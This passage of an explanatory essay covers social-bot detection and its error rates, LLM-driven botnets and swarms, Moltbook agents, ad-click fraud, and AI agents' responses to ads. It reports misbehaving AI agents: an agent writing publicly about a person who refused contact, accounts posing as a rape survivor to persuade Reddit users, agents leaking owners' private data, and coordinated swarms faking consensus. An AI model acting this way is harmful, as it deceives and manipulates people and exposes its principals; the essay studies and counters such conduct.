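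The recipient also needs an easy way to refuse. A reply such as van Rossum's "Stop" should put the address on a list that blocks every agent in the fleet, and the software should do this before the model composes an answer. The software should also prevent the agent from writing about the person elsewhere, as an agent did about Shambaugh. This takes almost no effort from an operator, but it leaves the work of refusing to the recipient. If a thousand operators each allow themselves one message before a refusal, a popular recipient has to refuse a thousand times. People have also learned not to answer spam, because a dishonest sender can learn from a reply that someone reads mail at that address.

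Human review before the first message deals with more of these problems than any other measure. The AI Village first told its agents to stop sending unsolicited email, and later began requiring approval. An agent now submits the recipient and the text, and a person approves the message only if it would be of substantial value to the recipient. Replies to people who wrote first are exempt. Binksmith explains that the agents often overestimated how much their messages would help people, or didn't consider it. The *AI Usage Policy* of webpack, a web development tool, similarly requires contributors to read everything a model has written for them before asking anyone else to read it.

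Review works partly because it requires the sender's attention, which a botnet can't steal the way it steals computing time. Someone who spends a minute on each message can approve at most 480 in an eight-hour day. For bulk mail, this gives up much of the time an agent saves, and operators will object to that. A tired reviewer may also start approving everything, and one who hopes to make a sale is a poor judge of what a stranger would value. It helps to show the reviewer how the agent found the address and what the recipient has published about being contacted, and to count how many of each reviewer's approved messages led to complaints.

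## Telling automated accounts from people on social platforms

The agent that thanked Rob Pike said it was an AI, but many automated accounts on social platforms pose as people. This matters because readers judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to share it. Since about 2010, researchers have trained software to find such accounts. It works well on bots like those it was trained on and much worse on others, and language models have removed some of the clues it used.

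Automation and deception are separate problems. Gorwa and Guilbeault distinguish social bots, which post and interact automatically, from sockpuppets, which are false identities usually run by people. Russia's Internet Research Agency allegedly employed hundreds of people to post under invented names. A perfect detector of automation would have missed them all, but it would have flagged an automated account that openly posts weather warnings.

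### How a detector learns

A detector needs examples of both kinds of account. Varol, Ferrara and colleagues (2017), in *Online Human-Bot Interactions*, began with about 15,000 Twitter bots and 16,000 accounts that belonged to people. An earlier team had caught the bots with honeypots, which are accounts set up to attract spammers. For each account, software turned the profile and up to 200 recent tweets into 1,150 numbers, called features. They describe:

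- the account, such as its age, the number of digits in its name and whether it still has the default picture
- its timing, such as the gaps between tweets
- its text, such as the length of tweets, the mix of nouns and verbs, and the emotions the words express
- its network, such as who retweets or mentions whom, and what those other accounts are like.

A learning program then looks for combinations of features that separate the two groups. Varol and colleagues used a random forest, a collection of decision trees that each classify an account through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether it is less than a month old. The trees' combined results give a score from 0 (probably a person) to 1 (probably a bot). Someone still has to choose the score above which an account counts as a bot.

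The detector gave a random bot a higher score than a random person 95% of the time on the original collection, compared with 50% for guessing. But those bots were several years old, so the researchers and four volunteers labelled 3,000 more recent accounts by hand. The figure fell to 85% on the newer accounts. A detector trained and tested on both collections reached 94%, but it could only learn what the labellers believed, and two people looking at the same account agreed only 75% of the time.

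### Estimating how many accounts are bots

Varol and colleagues then scored about 14 million English-language accounts that tweeted at least once a day on average, and estimated that 9% to 15% were bots. The low figure came from a detector trained on the older, simpler bots, and the high one from a detector trained on the hand-labelled accounts. Twitter's own estimate in 2014 was 5% to 8.5% of its users. *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization* (2022), a survey of such studies, found estimates of about 9% to 21% for accounts engaged in some kind of spam.

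The estimate is less certain than its range suggests. When the researchers weighted the hand-labelled sample to match Twitter's real mix of scores, the original detector agreed with the labels on 86% of accounts. It disagreed on the other 14%, which is about as large as the share of bots it was supposed to measure. People counted as bots partly offset bots counted as people, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel exactly. The labellers may also have mistaken the most convincing bots for people, in which case even 15% would be too low.

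As on a busy website, a detector that classifies most accounts correctly can still flag many people as bots. Suppose 5% of a platform's million accounts are bots, and a detector catches 90% of the bots and clears 95% of the people. It flags 45,000 of the 50,000 bots, but also 47,500 of the 950,000 people. It classifies nearly 95% of all accounts correctly, yet more than half of those it flags belong to people. The table shows how the same detector performs when bots are rarer or more common.

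| Share of accounts that are bots | Bots flagged | People flagged | Share of flagged accounts that are bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,000 | 49,500 | 15% |
| 5% | 45,000 | 47,500 | 49% |
| 15% | 135,000 | 42,500 | 76% |

In the middle case, a detector that catches 90% of bots would also have to correctly classify about 99.75% of people for 95% of the accounts it flags to be bots. A lower standard may be tolerable if a flag only leads to an extra check, but it is hard to defend if the platform deletes flagged accounts.

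Someone who wants only the total can correct for the errors:

true share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate).

In the example, this gives (9.25% − 5%) ÷ (90% − 5%) = 5%, the true share. But the correction depends heavily on knowing the false alarm rate. Someone who believed it was 7% would get 2.7%, a little over half the true share. The correction also doesn't show which flagged accounts belong to people.

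### Detectors on unfamiliar accounts

The work of Varol and colleagues became Botometer, a public tool that hundreds of academic papers mention. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, tested it on accounts that should have been easy to classify: members of the US Congress and the German parliament, mostly self-declared bots, and accounts from Botometer's own training data. They collected scores every day for three months in 2019 and weighted the accounts so that 15% were bots.

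At a threshold of 0.76, which an earlier study had used, Botometer missed about 80% of the bots, and 41% of the accounts it flagged belonged to people. When German politicians were the only people in the sample, they made up 76% of the flagged accounts. Scores also changed over time. About 27% of the self-declared bots crossed the threshold at least once in the three months, so a study's results could depend on the day researchers collected the scores.

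Botometer's developers replied that some of the politicians might have automated their accounts. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked all 27 politicians who scored above the threshold and found one whose account automatically copied her Facebook posts to Twitter. Most of the others had hardly tweeted. The missed bots are weaker evidence against the tool, because many were openly automated hobby projects, unlike the spammers in its training data. A later version performed better, though Rauchfleisch and Kaiser thought its training data for other languages was still inadequate.

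*Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets* (Hays, Schutzman and colleagues, 2023) helps explain why detectors with near-perfect published scores do badly on other data. In one of the most widely used collections of accounts, checking only whether an account had tweeted the word "earthquake" separated bots from people with 98% accuracy. The people in that collection came from a project on natural disasters, whose researchers had looked for users of that word. A complicated detector could therefore get an excellent score on this collection without learning anything useful about bots.

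In the same paper, most detectors trained on one collection did no better than guessing when tested on another, although they used only a few basic counts, such as followers and tweets. Training on every collection but one helped little. On six of the ten collections left out, the average of the detector's accuracy on bots and its accuracy on people was between 52% and 57%. The detector did better mainly where collections shared accounts or came from the same researchers.

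Gathering more collections in the same way is therefore unlikely to solve the problem. Platforms may have better detectors because they have information that outsiders lack, including browser fingerprints. But platforms keep their methods secret, and Hays and colleagues point out that they may have reasons to misstate how many bots they have.

### Numbers and influence

Two studies from 2018 seem to disagree about how much bots help spread misinformation. Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues, in *The spread of low-credibility content by social bots*, examined 14 million tweets linking to 400,000 articles. They found that bots amplified articles from unreliable sources soon after publication, before the articles went viral, and often aimed them at users with many followers. Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, in *The spread of true and false news online*, found that false stories spread farther and faster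 than true ones, even after they removed the accounts that a detector had flagged as bots.

Both results can be true because bots can amplify false stories without being the reason those stories reach more people than true ones. Suppose a false story reaches 1,500 people, 500 of them through bots, and a true story reaches 750, 250 of them through bots. Bots account for a third of each story's audience. Without them, the stories reach 1,000 and 500 people, so the false one still reaches twice as many. Bots could also help a particular unreliable article spread in its first minutes, even if they don't explain why people share false news in general.

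Detection errors weaken the second result in particular because, according to Rauchfleisch and Kaiser, the study relied on Botometer. If Botometer missed most bots there too, removing the flagged accounts left many bots in the data, so the study did not quite compare Twitter with and without bots.

A large network may also have a tiny audience. Russia's Internet Research Agency ran its 2016 Twitter campaign largely by hand. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) reports that 1% of users saw 70% of the campaign's content, and that researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. In August 2026, X (formerly Twitter) announced that it had found 200,000 Chinese bot accounts, which many readers connected with American opposition to data centres. Only 200 had posted against AI, according to TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese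 bot farm*. A Clemson University researcher found that most of the bots X had blamed got no engagement, according to *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* (Stan, 2026).

Still, likes and changed opinions are incomplete measures of influence. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) describes Russian campaigns as mostly trying to change what people talk about. The Clemson team therefore followed invented stories about Ukraine's president from social media into Google searches. Bots can also obstruct discussion. Gorwa and Guilbeault recount that in 2011 bots flooded the hashtags that Russian activists were using to discuss an election, which could work even if nobody believed the posts.

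Some campaigns may not need human readers. Schroeder and colleagues cite a pro-Kremlin network called Pravda, which copies its articles across hundreds of sites that few people visit. They infer that its main audience is the crawlers that collect training text for language models.

### Accounts that language models write

In *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (2023), Yang and Menczer described an early network of 1,140 Twitter accounts that appeared to use ChatGPT to write posts promoting suspicious websites. They found the network because some posts contained refusals with the phrase "as an AI language model". Neither the bot detector Botometer nor software for recognising machine-written text could distinguish the accounts from people's. An operator could have avoided discovery by filtering out that phrase, so the network is probably typical only of careless operators.

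In a later experiment, from November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used language models to write more than 1,700 comments in r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. The accounts posed as people, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. For some comments, another model first guessed the original poster's age, sex and politics from their earlier posts. The forum's moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers told them.

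A draft of the results reported that the comments changed people's stated views at three to six times the rate of human comments. This difference doesn't isolate the quality of the arguments, because an invented personal history can persuade readers who believe it, and the human comments were not part of a randomised comparison.

The forum banned undisclosed AI comments, and none of the participants had consented. The researchers argued that disclosure would have spoiled the test, that they had reviewed every comment before posting it, and that the public needed to know how persuasive such accounts could be. These seem to me poor reasons to deceive people about sexual violence, especially as researchers can study persuasion with volunteers. Schroeder and colleagues cite laboratory work in which language models shifted deeply held beliefs. After the moderators made the experiment public in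 April 2025, the researchers agreed not to publish the results.

*TRACE-Bot* (2026) reports that leading detectors are notably less accurate on bots driven by language models, because these bots vary their wording and adapt their behaviour. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) explains that standard tests often inflate detectors' performance by comparing bots with randomly chosen people. A better test would include people who post as often as bots do. It would also train the detector on a past election and test it on current posts, or train it on X and test it on another platform. Until a detector has passed tests like these, its error rate in use is unknown.

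Looking at many messages together may work better than judging each one separately. Grimme (2026), in *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams*, mixed GPT-written messages into real posts, scored each message, and looked for clusters by user, time and topic. The method recovered clear patterns from the planted campaigns. It also found growing amounts of AI-written content and coordinated activity in posts about the 2024 US election, but this finding is harder to check because nobody knows which of those posts a model wrote.

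### The warning about swarms

In a January 2026 article in *Science*, Schroeder and colleagues define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories and pursue a common goal while varying their tone and content. The agents adapt to people's reactions, need little human oversight and can work across platforms.

Older botnets repeated the same message until a platform's software promoted it. In a swarm of language-model agents, one might join a parenting group and another a football forum, each using the local slang. The operator could try many versions of a claim and pass the ones that got the best responses to the other agents. Readers would then see the same opinion in places that seemed unconnected and might take it for a consensus. These harms are conditional, and could be limited if, for example, people moved to smaller communities or relied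 more on established news outlets.

The most important disagreement is about what limited earlier campaigns. If it was the cost of writing, language models have removed the obstacle. If the campaigns struggled to get attention, adding thousands of accounts without followers achieves little. The Chinese network on X is evidence for this second view, and the Zurich accounts are evidence against it. The Zurich accounts needed no followers because they replied to people who had asked for arguments, and a swarm could do the same in any busy forum.

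*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026), a later paper on Africa that shares two authors with the article, is more specific about timing. It describes swarms as a plausible escalation in the near future and people working with AI tools as the more likely threat for now. Accounts run by such people are also harder for automation detectors to identify, because a person approves or edits some of the posts.

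### Finding the people on Moltbook

Only AI agents were supposed to post on Moltbook, a forum that opened in late January 2026, so researchers had to look for people rather than bots. The agents ran on OpenClaw, which wakes each agent at intervals to read the forum and decide whether to post. Within days they seemed to have founded a religion and written manifestos against humanity, drawing press coverage worldwide. But Li (2026) recounts in *The Moltbook Illusion* that security researchers traced the site's claimed 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 human accounts, and that 404 Media found a flaw that let people post as any agent.

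Li tried to separate the agents' own activity from their operators' prompting by measuring how regularly they posted. The measure is

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap.

Li measured how regularly each agent posted by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts by their mean. An agent with gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours scores 0.18, while one with gaps of 1, 1, 2 and 12 hours has the same mean gap but scores 1.16. Li classed agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced, reasoning that people interrupt an agent's schedule. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this test and 54.8% were human-influenced.

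Those percentages are weak evidence, because an agent can post irregularly without anyone prompting it. Suppose an agent wakes every four hours and posts with probability *p*. The gaps between its posts then have a coefficient of variation of √(1 − *p*), so it counts as autonomous only if it posts more than three quarters of the times it wakes. Turning off the agent's laptop for a weekend has a larger effect. Twenty gaps of four hours and one of 60 give a coefficient of about 1.8, well into the human-influenced range.

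Li checked the method mainly against a security shutdown, after which every agent had to log in again. Li reports in one passage that the irregular accounts returned first, but in another that the regular agents resumed before human operators did. Li also says the shutdown lasted 44 hours, but the stated start and end are almost 68 hours apart.

The paper's best-known finding is that none of six viral themes, including the religion and the manifestos, began with a clearly autonomous agent. Li could classify the first poster's timing for only four of them. If 15.3% of agents are autonomous, four agents chosen at random would include no autonomous ones about half the time. The timing is therefore only weak evidence of human involvement in the viral posts, though such involvement is still likely because people could easily post as agents.

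Changing the agents' instructions and observing the effect is a better way to separate the causes. *Form Without Function* (2026) found that hard limits changed the agents' behaviour overnight, but that the agents largely ignored softer guidance. Posting volume and spam changed with the instructions, so they depend on configuration. The agents' flattering tone and similar vocabulary stayed the same, which suggests that both come from the models.

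Owners also influence agents without trying to. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) matched 10,659 Moltbook agents with their owners' Twitter accounts and compared 43 features of their writing, including topics, mood and sentence length. Agents resembled their own owners more than they resembled randomly chosen users. This was true even of agents with no public description, so the researchers suggest that agents absorb their owners' habits through everyday use. But OpenClaw also reads private instruction files, and owners who left the public description blank may have filled those in.

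The same study found that 34.6% of the agents revealed sensitive personal information about their owners, such as their job, health or finances. Agents that resembled their owners more closely were slightly more likely to do so. An agent that posts in public should therefore not have access to its owner's private files and conversations.

It may be impossible to divide agents neatly into autonomous and prompted ones. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), one set of instructions gave Moltbook agents "FULL autonomy to act independently" and told them that engaging was better than staying silent. Such an agent chooses its own words and subjects, but it posts so readily because a person told it to. *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that harmful posts on Moltbook need not reflect the agent's intent, since an operator can configure it to spam or manipulate.

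### When the text no longer reveals the author

The easiest remedy is a label. A deployer can state in an account's name and profile that it is automated and who runs it, as some laws require. This makes the account somewhat less persuasive. It doesn't stop operators who lie, and may even help them, because readers who get used to labels could take an unlabelled account for a person. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that platforms also offer an optional filter that marks or hides posts likely to come from a swarm. If the filter used the detector in the earlier example and 5% of accounts were bots, it would mark more people than bots. Operators could also file false reports to train it to mark their opponents.

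Proof of personhood is evidence that a distinct person holds an account, ideally without revealing their name. It would make posing as thousands of people harder for a single operator. But it disadvantages people who have no identity documents or who would be in danger if a government linked them to their posts, and biometric checks such as face scans create further privacy risks. Schroeder and colleagues therefore favour letting verified people post anonymously, with repeated checks because criminals can hijack verified accounts. A verified person can still hand the account to an agent, so the proof limits the number of accounts but doesn't establish who wrote the posts.

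Limits on new accounts slow an operator who needs many of them quickly. A platform might allow only a few posts a day in the first month, or charge a small fee. But real newcomers face the same limits, often just when they have an urgent question, and a patient operator can prepare accounts a year in advance. A fee of a dollar a month would exclude some teenagers, but a government could easily pay the $10,000 a month it would need for 10,000 accounts.

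A limit on posts, like a limit on page requests, has to cover all of an owner's agents together. Moltbook nominally allowed each agent one post every half hour, so an owner with 88 agents, the average number, could post more than 4,200 times a day.

Coordination can be detected without deciding who or what wrote each post. On Moltbook, four accounts wrote about a third of the comments that Li collected, nearly all on one day. When more than one of them commented on the same post, their comments were within a minute of each other 76% of the time. If two unrelated accounts each commented at a random moment in the first 24 minutes, that would happen about 8% of the time. A filter that looked for repeated text would probably have missed these accounts, because their comments were more varied than those of ordinary accounts.

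An operator can respond to the detection of coordinated activity by adding random delays and giving each account different targets, though this makes a campaign slower and harder to run. Such detection does more harm to people who coordinate openly. A union that asks its members to post at noon produces the same burst of activity as a bot farm, and so do football fans after a goal. A platform that acts on timing alone will silence some of these people, so a person should review the evidence before the platform removes accounts, and the account owners need a way to appeal.

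A deployer with several agents on one platform can avoid being mistaken for a bot farm by naming the common operator on every account. The agents should not vote for one another's posts or join the same discussion as if they were strangers. One account is enough to express a view they all share.

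## Keeping automated visits out of advertising counts and payments

A bot that loads or clicks an advertisement can cost the advertiser money even if nobody notices the bot, whereas a social bot achieves little without an audience. Advertisers pay to reach people, so the industry tries to remove automated visits from its counts, while criminals try to get them counted. Language-model agents complicate this filtering because they may click an ad with no intent to defraud anyone, and some then buy the product.

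### How a false click earns money

Advertisers pay for views, for clicks, or for results such as a sale or a sign-up, which the industry calls conversions. Pearce, Dave and colleagues (2014), in *Characterizing Large-Scale Click Fraud in ZeroAccess*, describe what happens when someone clicks a search company's ad on another website:

1. A script on the page asks an ad server for ads. The server records a view and sends them.
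2. The reader clicks. The browser first contacts the ad server, which records the click and the site it came from, then sends the browser on to the advertiser.
3. If the reader buys something, a script on the advertiser's thank-you page tells the ad server, which uses a cookie to match the sale to the click.

The advertiser owes money for the click even if the reader leaves at once. The search company typically keeps 30% and pays 70% to the publisher, the industry's name for a site that shows ads. A publisher can also supply the ads to smaller sites and share its income with them. If a click costs $1 and the publisher passes on 50 cents to a smaller site, the publisher keeps 20 cents and the search company 30 cents. All three earn the same from a false click, and only the advertiser loses. Pearce and colleagues found chains of as many as 13 domains, so the search company may not know that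 the smaller site exists.

Advertisers buy most other ads through automated auctions. *The Hunt for 3ve* (2018), a technical report by Google and the security firm White Ops (now Human Security), explains that these auctions take place billions of times a day, in the milliseconds before a page loads. A publisher's software sends a bid request offering the ad space, and advertisers' software bids on it. A fraudster can fake the visitor, the page or both.

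### ZeroAccess

ZeroAccess was a botnet with an estimated 1.9 million infected computers in August 2013. One of its programs opened a browser in a hidden window, visited a list of sites and clicked their ads. Another, called Serpent, waited until the computer's owner searched for something and clicked a result, then sent the owner to a related ad instead. Serpent was very hard to detect because the ad network received a visit from a real person, who might buy something.

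Pearce and colleagues estimated what ZeroAccess cost advertisers, using records from a large ad network. They identified 54 sellers of traffic whose clicks came mainly from ZeroAccess and together exceeded 100,000 a day. They doubled that number to allow for sellers they couldn't classify with confidence, and multiplied it by five because only 367 of the 1,766 clicks they traced had passed through this network. That gave about a million clicks a day, which at 10 cents each cost advertisers about $100,000 a day. Both multipliers are rough, and the researchers thought the estimate might be right to within a factor of ten.

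On 5 December 2013 Microsoft and Europol seized the servers that directed the botnet's ad clicking. The infected computers could still pass software to one another, so the operators distributed a new version within hours. A day later, for unknown reasons, they stopped the fraud with an update that contained the words "WHITE FLAG". They started again in March 2014, and the botnet was still clicking ads that August.

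Ad networks had a partial defence called smart pricing, which lowers the price of clicks from publishers whose visitors seldom buy. Suppose a publisher sends an advertiser 100 real visitors, of whom ten buy something, and then adds 100 false clicks. Its conversion rate falls from 10% to 5%, so the network halves its price per click. The advertiser still pays the same for each sale, and the false clicks earn the publisher nothing extra. The sellers linked to ZeroAccess had conversion rates as low as a third of those in a random sample, and the network discounted their clicks. Serpent's real visitors apparently didn't buy enough to prevent the discount.

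### Methbot and 3ve

Methbot faked both the visitors and the pages. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two International Cybercriminal Rings Dismantled and Eight Defendants Indicted*, its operators rented more than 1,900 servers and used them to load ads on fake pages under more than 5,000 spoofed domain names. Their software faked mouse movements, stopped videos midway and appeared to be logged in to Facebook. They also leased more than 650,000 IP addresses and registered them to look like home users' addresses. Between September 2014 and December 2016, businesses paid over $7 million for ads that nobody saw. At its estimated rate, ZeroAccess would have cost advertisers that much in 70 days. That estimate is an extrapolation, whereas prosecutors had to document Methbot's revenue.

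Investigators discovered 3ve while studying Methbot. It had three branches. The indictment concerned one that allegedly used hidden browsers on more than 1.7 million infected computers and cost businesses over $29 million between December 2015 and October 2018. Another ran on data-centre servers and hid them partly behind blocks of IP addresses it had taken over by announcing false internet routes. Google and White Ops estimate that 3ve sent 3 to 12 billion bid requests a day at its peak, though a bid request earns nothing unless an advertiser buys the space.

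Blocking known addresses would only have interrupted 3ve, because its operators quickly found new ones. Google and White Ops instead formed a group of companies that secretly observed it for months. In late 2018 police in three countries arrested three of the eight men charged over 3ve and Methbot, and the FBI took control of 31 domains used for ad fraud. 3ve's bid requests fell nearly to zero within 18 hours after the takedown began. A jury convicted one of Methbot's operators, Aleksandr Zhukov, in May 2021. The U.S. Department of Justice reports that he received ten years in prison and had to forfeit $3.8 million.

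### Two classes of invalid traffic, and a list of sellers

The Media Rating Council, which accredits companies that measure audiences, has a standard that divides invalid traffic into two classes (quoted in Adalytics' *On pre-bid bot detection and filtration*). Routine checks can find general invalid traffic, such as bots on a published list or visits from known data centres. Sophisticated invalid traffic, which includes bots that pose as people, takes deeper analysis to find. DoubleVerify (2025), which sells bot detection to advertisers, equates the sophisticated class with true ad fraud, but the Council's examples of that class include monitoring and testing tools, which need not defraud anyone. The classes depend on how hard the traffic is to detect, so an honest agent in an ordinary browser could fall into the sophisticated one.

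To expose forged pages, publishers can list their authorised sellers in a public file called ads.txt. A newspaper at news.example might publish this:

```
adexchange.example, 4821, DIRECT
reseller.example, 90377, RESELLER
```

The first line means the newspaper itself controls account 4821 at that exchange. The second authorises another company to resell the newspaper's ad space through account 90377. If a bid request offers space on news.example through account 5555, the buyer can see that the account isn't listed and decline. Payment was the weak point of spam, and ads.txt also works by keeping money from the fraudster.

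When Google and White Ops checked 3ve's bid requests from early 2018, 80.3% came from sellers that the relevant ads.txt files did not authorise. Buyers who checked the files could have refused those requests, but checking is voluntary. The other fifth came from authorised sellers and would have passed the check. Checking ads.txt also does not catch bots that visit a publisher's real page.

Exchanges can publish a matching file, sellers.json, that lists the owner of each account. This helps buyers trace a chain of resellers. However, Pearce and colleagues doubted that resellers would enforce this kind of identification, since everyone in the chain profits from the false clicks.

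### The dispute over ads served to bots

Many advertisers also pay verification firms to identify bots. A firm can check the visitor before the advertiser bids, or check after the ad appears and remove invalid views from the bill.

In March 2025 the research company Adalytics published an analysis of three crawlers that visited more than two million websites for harmless purposes such as archiving pages. Websites showed these bots ads from the US Navy and other advertisers, even though some of the bots openly identified themselves. In Adalytics' sample, software from the verification firm Integral Ad Science labelled 17% of page views by declared bots as human, and 77% of those by undeclared bots. In some cases the software recognised a bot and the page still showed ads. Laura Edelson, a computer scientist quoted by PPC Land, suggested that bots that declare themselves should be easy to tell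 from people.

DoubleVerify replied on 7 April that Adalytics had confused serving an ad with charging for it. The Media Rating Council requires firms to filter bots after the bid, but filtering before the bid is optional. DoubleVerify said that technical limits might let general invalid traffic through before the bid in under 0.3% of impressions, and that it removed these from the billable count. It also objected that over 90% of the examples came from URLScan, a security tool that does not identify itself by default. The company reviewed all 115 examples and said it had correctly detected every one for which it still had full data. More than half showed no sign that DoubleVerify had measured the ad.

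DoubleVerify is right that showing an ad to a bot doesn't prove that anyone paid for it. But Adalytics had also reported signs in some advertisers' log files and invoices that they were charged for ads served to declared bots, and DoubleVerify can't tell from its own records what every other company billed. Filtering after the bid works only if somebody eventually recognises the bot. Integral Ad Science's labels give reason to doubt that this happens, though they aren't evidence about DoubleVerify. A bot expert told AdExchanger that the technology itself had failed, and AdExchanger suggested outdated lists of data-centre addresses as one possible cause. Adalytics and DoubleVerify both sell services to advertisers, so neither is neutral.

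Publishers, resellers and exchanges that take a share of each sale earn more when bot visits are counted, and advertisers pay for the excess. Honest publishers also lose money because they compete with forged ad space that costs almost nothing to produce. Ad networks gain at first but may lose customers who stop trusting their numbers. Verification firms have mixed incentives because advertisers pay them to find bots, but DoubleVerify and Integral Ad Science also sell services to publishers, who lose income whenever a firm rejects a visit.

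### What agents do when they see an ad

Stöckl and Nitu (2025), in *Are AI Agents interacting with Online Ads?*, built a mock hotel site and gave four agents ten holiday tasks, such as booking a romantic trip. Each agent tried every task ten times. Three of the agents used different models with the same browser program, and the fourth was OpenAI's Operator.

| Agent | Clicks on the banner | Clicks on sponsored listings | Bookings through an ad |
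|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59 | 12 | 65 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 | 0 | 51 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 29 | 3 | 32 |
| Operator | 47 | 20 | Not broken down |

For the first three, 148 of 162 ad clicks ended in a booking. Ordinary sites should not expect rates this high, because most tasks included an instruction to book, and the banner offered a romantic luxury trip, close to what many of the tasks called for. When the task was to find a cheap hotel, the agents nearly always chose the cheapest one, whatever the ads offered.

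Clicks were also a poor measure of the ad's influence. When the researchers replaced the banner's text with an image, Claude's clicks on it fell from 59 to 27. But Claude also chose the advertised hotel from the ordinary listings 24 times, and mentioned the banner's content each time when explaining its choice. An advertiser paying per click would not have been charged for those 24 choices.

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025), however, a "Sponsored" tag made all three models tested less likely to choose a product, while an endorsement made them more likely to. The experiment showed the models a mock shop with eight products at a time and randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels. Its results are probably compatible with the hotel results, because it isolated the effect of the tag, while the hotel banner also offered a discount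 on something the user wanted. After an update, one model also switched from favoring products in the bottom row to favoring those in the top row. A model update could therefore change an advertiser's results overnight, even if the ads and what people want stay the same.

Site owners can also influence how often agents click ads. *Machine-Readable Ads* (2025) found that adding descriptive labels to a page's code could make agents reliably click ads they had ignored. The labels also help people who use screen readers, so their presence is not evidence of fraud, but a publisher paid per click has a financial reason to add them for agents.

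Some ads now reach agents without a web page. Agents often call outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets a model use tools such as a product search. In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) examined 101,363 open MCP services and found evidence of advertising on 0.57% of them. That share is a minimum, because they couldn't test services that require a login. Of the 6,499 ads they collected, only 9.3% had an explicit sponsored label, and about 65% of the links hid their destination. An agent can therefore follow a paid link without any sign that it is one.

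### When the agent is the customer

Google's definition of invalid traffic covers clicks that may artificially inflate an advertiser's costs. It lists robots and automated clicking tools, and includes accidental clicks, so an agent's click can be invalid even if nobody intended fraud. It is less clear whether a click that leads to a sale inflates costs artificially. The Media Rating Council's 2020 standard makes an exception for legitimate browsing from a virtual machine, which might cover an agent in a cloud browser, although the exception was almost certainly not written with shopping agents in mind.

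Payment companies, by contrast, are preparing to accept purchases by agents. Visa has a protocol for them, and in September 2025 OpenAI announced a way to buy products inside ChatGPT. An agent's click on an ad could therefore count as invalid, while its purchase during the same visit counts as an ordinary sale.

Suppose an advertiser buys 10,000 clicks at $0.80, for $8,000 in total, and 8% come from agents that never buy. The other 9,200 clicks come from people, so each human click really costs

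$8,000 ÷ 9,200 ≈ $0.87.

Now suppose 2% of the people buy something. The table compares three cases. In the last one, 5% of the agents' clicks also lead to a sale.

| Clicks the advertiser pays for | Sales | Advertising cost per sale |
|---|---|---|
| 9,200 by people | 184 | $40.00 |
| 9,200 by people, 800 by agents that never buy | 184 | $43.48 |
| 9,200 by people, 800 by agents that sometimes buy | 224 | $35.71 |

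In the second case, removing the agents saves the advertiser money. In the third, the advertiser could lose 40 sales if a filter keeps agents away from the ads. If the filter only removes their clicks from the bill, the advertiser gets those sales free and the publisher that supplied them earns nothing.

If each sale brings in $50 before advertising costs, a click from a person is worth $1 on average, one from a buying agent is worth $2.50, and one from any other agent is worth nothing. Advertisers can therefore no longer value a visit just by knowing whether the visitor is human.

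A genuine shopping agent can still be a bad deal for advertisers. An agent that clicks ads for 20 shops and buys from one has the 5% rate in the example, and the shops together pay $16 for the sale. A more thorough agent that clicks 200 ads before buying costs them $160.

Smart pricing suits such agents better than a ban on bots because it values clicks by their results. But an agent may click the ad in a cloud browser and leave its user to pay on a phone. The cookie then can't connect the sale to the click, so the publisher's traffic looks worse than it is. Fraudsters can also exploit smart pricing if the advertiser counts newsletter sign-ups as conversions, because their agents can easily fill in the form. A completed payment is much harder to fake at scale, particularly if the advertiser waits until the deadline for returns has passed.

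The case for counting only people is stronger when advertisers pay for views. A car company may want people to remember its name next year. An agent that loads the ad while looking up a recipe doesn't help with that, even if its user later buys a car.

### Keeping agents out of the count

A deployer should stop agents from loading ads that their task doesn't require. The code between the agent and its browser can block requests to known ad servers, which prevents most false views and clicks. The site earns no ad income from the visit, but it shouldn't be paid for an automated view anyway. If its owner wants to be paid for agents' visits, charging for access is more honest than charging advertisers for ads that nobody sees.

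Ad blocking is less effective with MCP tools. EasyList, a widely used list of ad addresses, matched only 4.5% of the ads that Pouryousef and colleagues found, because many links led first to the service's own site. An agent should therefore open only the links it needs. To reach a particular shop, it can go straight to the shop's address instead of through an ad.

The agent should also identify itself, ideally by signing its requests. When Pearce and colleagues followed ad links for their research, they had their browser identify itself as the scraper cURL so that advertisers would not have to pay. Identification isn't enough by itself, since Adalytics found ads served to declared bots. But it also found that some publishers consistently withheld ads from the crawler that identified itself, which would have been harder with an anonymous one.

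An agent can reasonably click a sponsored result when it is the best answer to the user's request. The deployer should log the click and prevent retries from making the fleet click the same ad repeatedly. For clicks that may have been accidental, *PP3D* (2025), a study of manipulative web pages, estimates the harm cautiously by counting every move to another company's domain as an ad click, which overstates the cost. At $0.80 per click, a fleet that made 500 such moves a day would cost advertisers at most $400 a day. Deployers whose own sites carry ads should block those ads before testing agents there, or they will be paid for their own bots' visits.

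A site owner who buys ads can sort clicks into those from declared agents, suspected agents and everyone else, then compare sales per click. The declared group will be incomplete, because every open-source agent that Fayolle and colleagues tested had features for avoiding detection. A small group can also show no sales by chance. If 2% of clicks normally lead to a sale, 100 genuine clicks will produce none about 13% of the time.

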